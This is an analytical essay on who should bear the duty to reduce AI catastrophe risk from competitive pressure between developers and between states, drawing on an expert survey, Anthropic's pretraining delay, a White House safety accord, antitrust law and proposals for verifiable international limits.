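Damages and fines are of little use after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to collect them. Forward-looking responsibility, the duty to prevent or reduce a harm that has not happened, therefore matters most for the worst cases. A specific party has to hold that duty. When the risk factor is competitive pressure, each obvious candidate can say the duty belongs to someone else. A developer can say it can't end the race alone, and a government can say it doesn't build the systems.

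### Who can act, who should and who contributes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses three criteria for responsibility: capability, which is whether an actor has the skills and resources to address a risk; obligation, which is how far the actor should take the lead; and causal influence, which is how much the actor contributes to the harm.

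In the three-developer example, the criteria point to different actors. The developers create the pressure, but none of them can remove it alone, because any two are enough to sustain it. A regulator did nothing to create the race, but could relieve much of the pressure by requiring the same tests of every developer. Whether the regulator is obliged to do so depends largely on its legal mandate.

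When the criteria conflict, it makes sense to start with capability, because assigning a duty to someone who can't carry it out prevents nothing. The regulator should therefore lead. Causal influence can then determine who bears the cost, so the developers should pay for the inspections and hand over their test records. If the regulator has no mandate, lawmakers have the duty to give it one.

If duties are assigned first by capability, an actor could escape a duty by staying incapable. A government that closed its AI testing institute would be less able to check models, but it shouldn't be less responsible for checking them. An actor with a clear obligation should have to acquire the means to meet it or ask for them publicly. Similarly, a developer that can't end the race can still ask the government to bind all three.

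### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues put these questions to experts in the Delphi survey that counts competition as a risk in itself. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The experts gave ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October and November they saw how everyone had answered and read anonymous comments, and could then revise their ratings. Anonymity lets people learn from one another without deferring to the most prominent. The survey had three rounds, and 214 of the experts completed them all.

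The experts rated only risks they knew about. Of these experts, 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, where a race between developers or states makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

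They did this for two scenarios. In one, companies and governments carry on as they are. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These are the average chances of a catastrophe for four of the 24 risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
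| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The 16.6% figure has a 95% interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. It happens to match Ord's one in six, but Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over a century, whereas a $100 billion loss with no deaths would count toward this figure.

Competition shows the largest proportional fall in the table. The experts may think it is easier to reduce than the other dangers. One expert suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company, police one another through it and set minimum standards, with a little government encouragement. The same expert was less confident about races between countries. But Saeri and colleagues said so little about the mitigations that each expert may have imagined a different set, and some measures may already have been under way.

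The experts also rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 for responsibility and for vulnerability. For responsibility, developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same on most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, and users received no more than a moderate rating. The experts considered these last two groups less responsible than developers but more vulnerable, giving them 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk, compared with 3 or 4 for developers.

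In a comment on competitive dynamics, one expert said governance bodies are highly vulnerable too, because a race can change their priorities and leads developers to lobby for weaker rules. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the two groups with the most responsibility could weaken together. This would be a common-cause failure, in which the same pressure that leads a developer to shorten its tests also weakens the regulator that should require them.

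The percentages are opinions and may be too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. Among those who named an employer, only nine worked for frontier AI companies and 12 for governments, so few of the raters came from the groups they held most responsible.

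The ratings of responsibility are also hard to turn into duties. Experts gave a single score that didn't separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive. A 5 for governments could mean that an expert thought governments had helped to cause the problem or that they were able to solve it. The experts also weren't asked which measures would work.

### Why a duty on one developer does little

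Suppose each of the three developers makes one release under pressure, and whether one release ends in catastrophe doesn't affect the others. The example's illustrative numbers give these chances of at least one catastrophe:

| What changes | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% |
| A alone restores its testing and containment | 2.2% |
| A does so, and B makes an extra release in the meantime | 3.2% |
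| All three run full tests | 1.2% |
| The pressure on all three disappears | 0.6% |

A achieves only a third as much by restoring its own safeguards as removing the pressure would, and it alone bears the losses from the delay. If its customers move to B and B responds with another release, the world ends up in slightly more danger than before. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic making a similar point, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is".

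Requiring everyone to run the same tests works much better, because nobody falls behind by complying. But the pressure remains, so containment stays weak and the risk falls only to 1.2% rather than 0.6%.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

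The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff will presumably keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the later training run will benefit from them.

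Anthropic, however, wanted time to improve the safeguards on one model, so two to three days is a poor measure of what it was trying to do. Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. The delay does very little to slow the race unless rivals respond to it.

Models of AI races disagree about how rivals respond to restraint, and other developers' response would be evidence on this question. If they slow down too, that would support Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who expect credible restraint to spread, whereas using the six weeks to catch up would support Tan. A single case will be hard to interpret, because rivals have their own reasons to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training after a security breach, according to its chief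 executive, Sam Altman. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

Amodei proposes something closer to that in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under one of its five principles for legislation, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that such a wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it lasted throughout that period. These are medians of very wide ranges, but they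 suggest that a rule about how companies use their models would delay automation far more than postponing one training run. A legal waiting period would also ease the competitive pressure itself, since no company would lose ground to rivals that had to wait as long.

Amodei thinks competition can spread good practice without a law. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is plausible for practices that attract staff and cost little, but less so for a long, expensive delay. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that we can't rely on the industry to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's worries didn't lead Anthropic to postpone its share sale. Karpf adds that banks heed their inspectors only because the government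 backs those inspectors with serious penalties.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that applies to several leading developers at once. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

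On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January. Faisal notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

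Because all six companies make the same promises, none falls behind its main rivals by hiring an auditor. But an auditor relieves the pressure to cut tests only if a bad report can delay a release. Under a voluntary accord, a company could ignore the report and release on time, while a rival that acted on its own auditor's report could lose a month. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. That would make a much larger difference than the dates, but even then, none of the dated steps would limit how fast a company may develop its models.

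### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

If three developers are each willing to slow down provided the others do, the simplest solution would be a contract. Antitrust law makes that risky because it restricts what competitors may agree to.

American law allows rivals to reach similar opinions separately, and it generally protects companies that ask the government for regulation, even if they ask together. Public calls for a slowdown therefore carry fairly little legal risk for the companies. A promise to delay a model if a rival delays its own would carry much more.

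Such a promise might violate antitrust law even if it is made with good intentions. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous work. In effect, it argued that competitive pressure was a risk factor. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

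The antitrust risk of a safety agreement depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for finding flaws doesn't restrict any company's output, but agreeing on a release date does. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but companies might then use safety talks to keep prices high or shut out newcomers.

Antitrust law therefore strengthens the case for making government the lead actor. Congress can set a common limit that developers can't safely set themselves, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In the meantime, the task force is well placed to give guidance on which kinds of cooperation are allowed, since one of its two leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

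### Rivalry between states

Congress can't bind Chinese developers, and no regulator stands above both governments. Each can restrain its own companies, but ending the rivalry takes both.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much the United States could achieve alone. Amodei favours slowing down at home while seeking coordination with China and keeping export controls, but rejects a pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. The pause would buy time and show China that the offer is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

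Whether the United States needs an international agreement depends on how long it would take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a few months of extra safety work were enough, the United States could take that time without an agreement. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, in which case only an international agreement could provide the time. Nobody knows how long it will take, which is a reason to start negotiating before the answer is clear.

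Any deal would need a way to check that both sides were keeping it. Anthropic has suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Inspectors could count missiles, but a data centre may look much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Amodei's essay welcomes a smaller step that is already under way, White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't slow either country down, but it might stop one from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

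### A record for each factor

Whoever manages these risks can keep track of the duties with a short record for each factor. The entries in this example reflect the position in early December 2026, and the choice of owners is only a suggestion:

| | Competitive pressure among US developers | Rivalry between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Director of National Intelligence, as a leader of the task force | US secretary of state |
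| Power to act | Can convene the companies and agree dates, but not compel them | Can negotiate, but not bind China |
| Measure | The same minimum tests for every developer before release | An incident hotline, then limits that both sides can verify |
| Indicator | Hours of testing per release, with and without a rival's release expected | Share of known incidents that each side reported promptly |
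| Review date | February 1, 2027, after the accord's January deadlines | Every six months, because the US lead may be no longer than that |
| If the owner fails | Congress gives a regulator power to block releases | The president takes over the talks |

Each factor has one owner because people who share a duty can each assume that someone else is doing it. The owner of competitive pressure lacks the power to impose the measure, so the first task is to ask Congress for it. The indicator should track how the factor does harm. Counting the auditors companies have hired would show whether the companies were keeping to the accord, but not whether they had stopped cutting their tests short.

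The last row is the easiest to leave out. Anthropic's old commitment to pause had an owner and a measure, but nobody outside the company could enforce it, and the duty lapsed when the company changed its policy. A fallback is stronger if it takes effect without a new decision. For example, a law could bar developers from releasing a more capable model after the review date until the regulator has set minimum tests.
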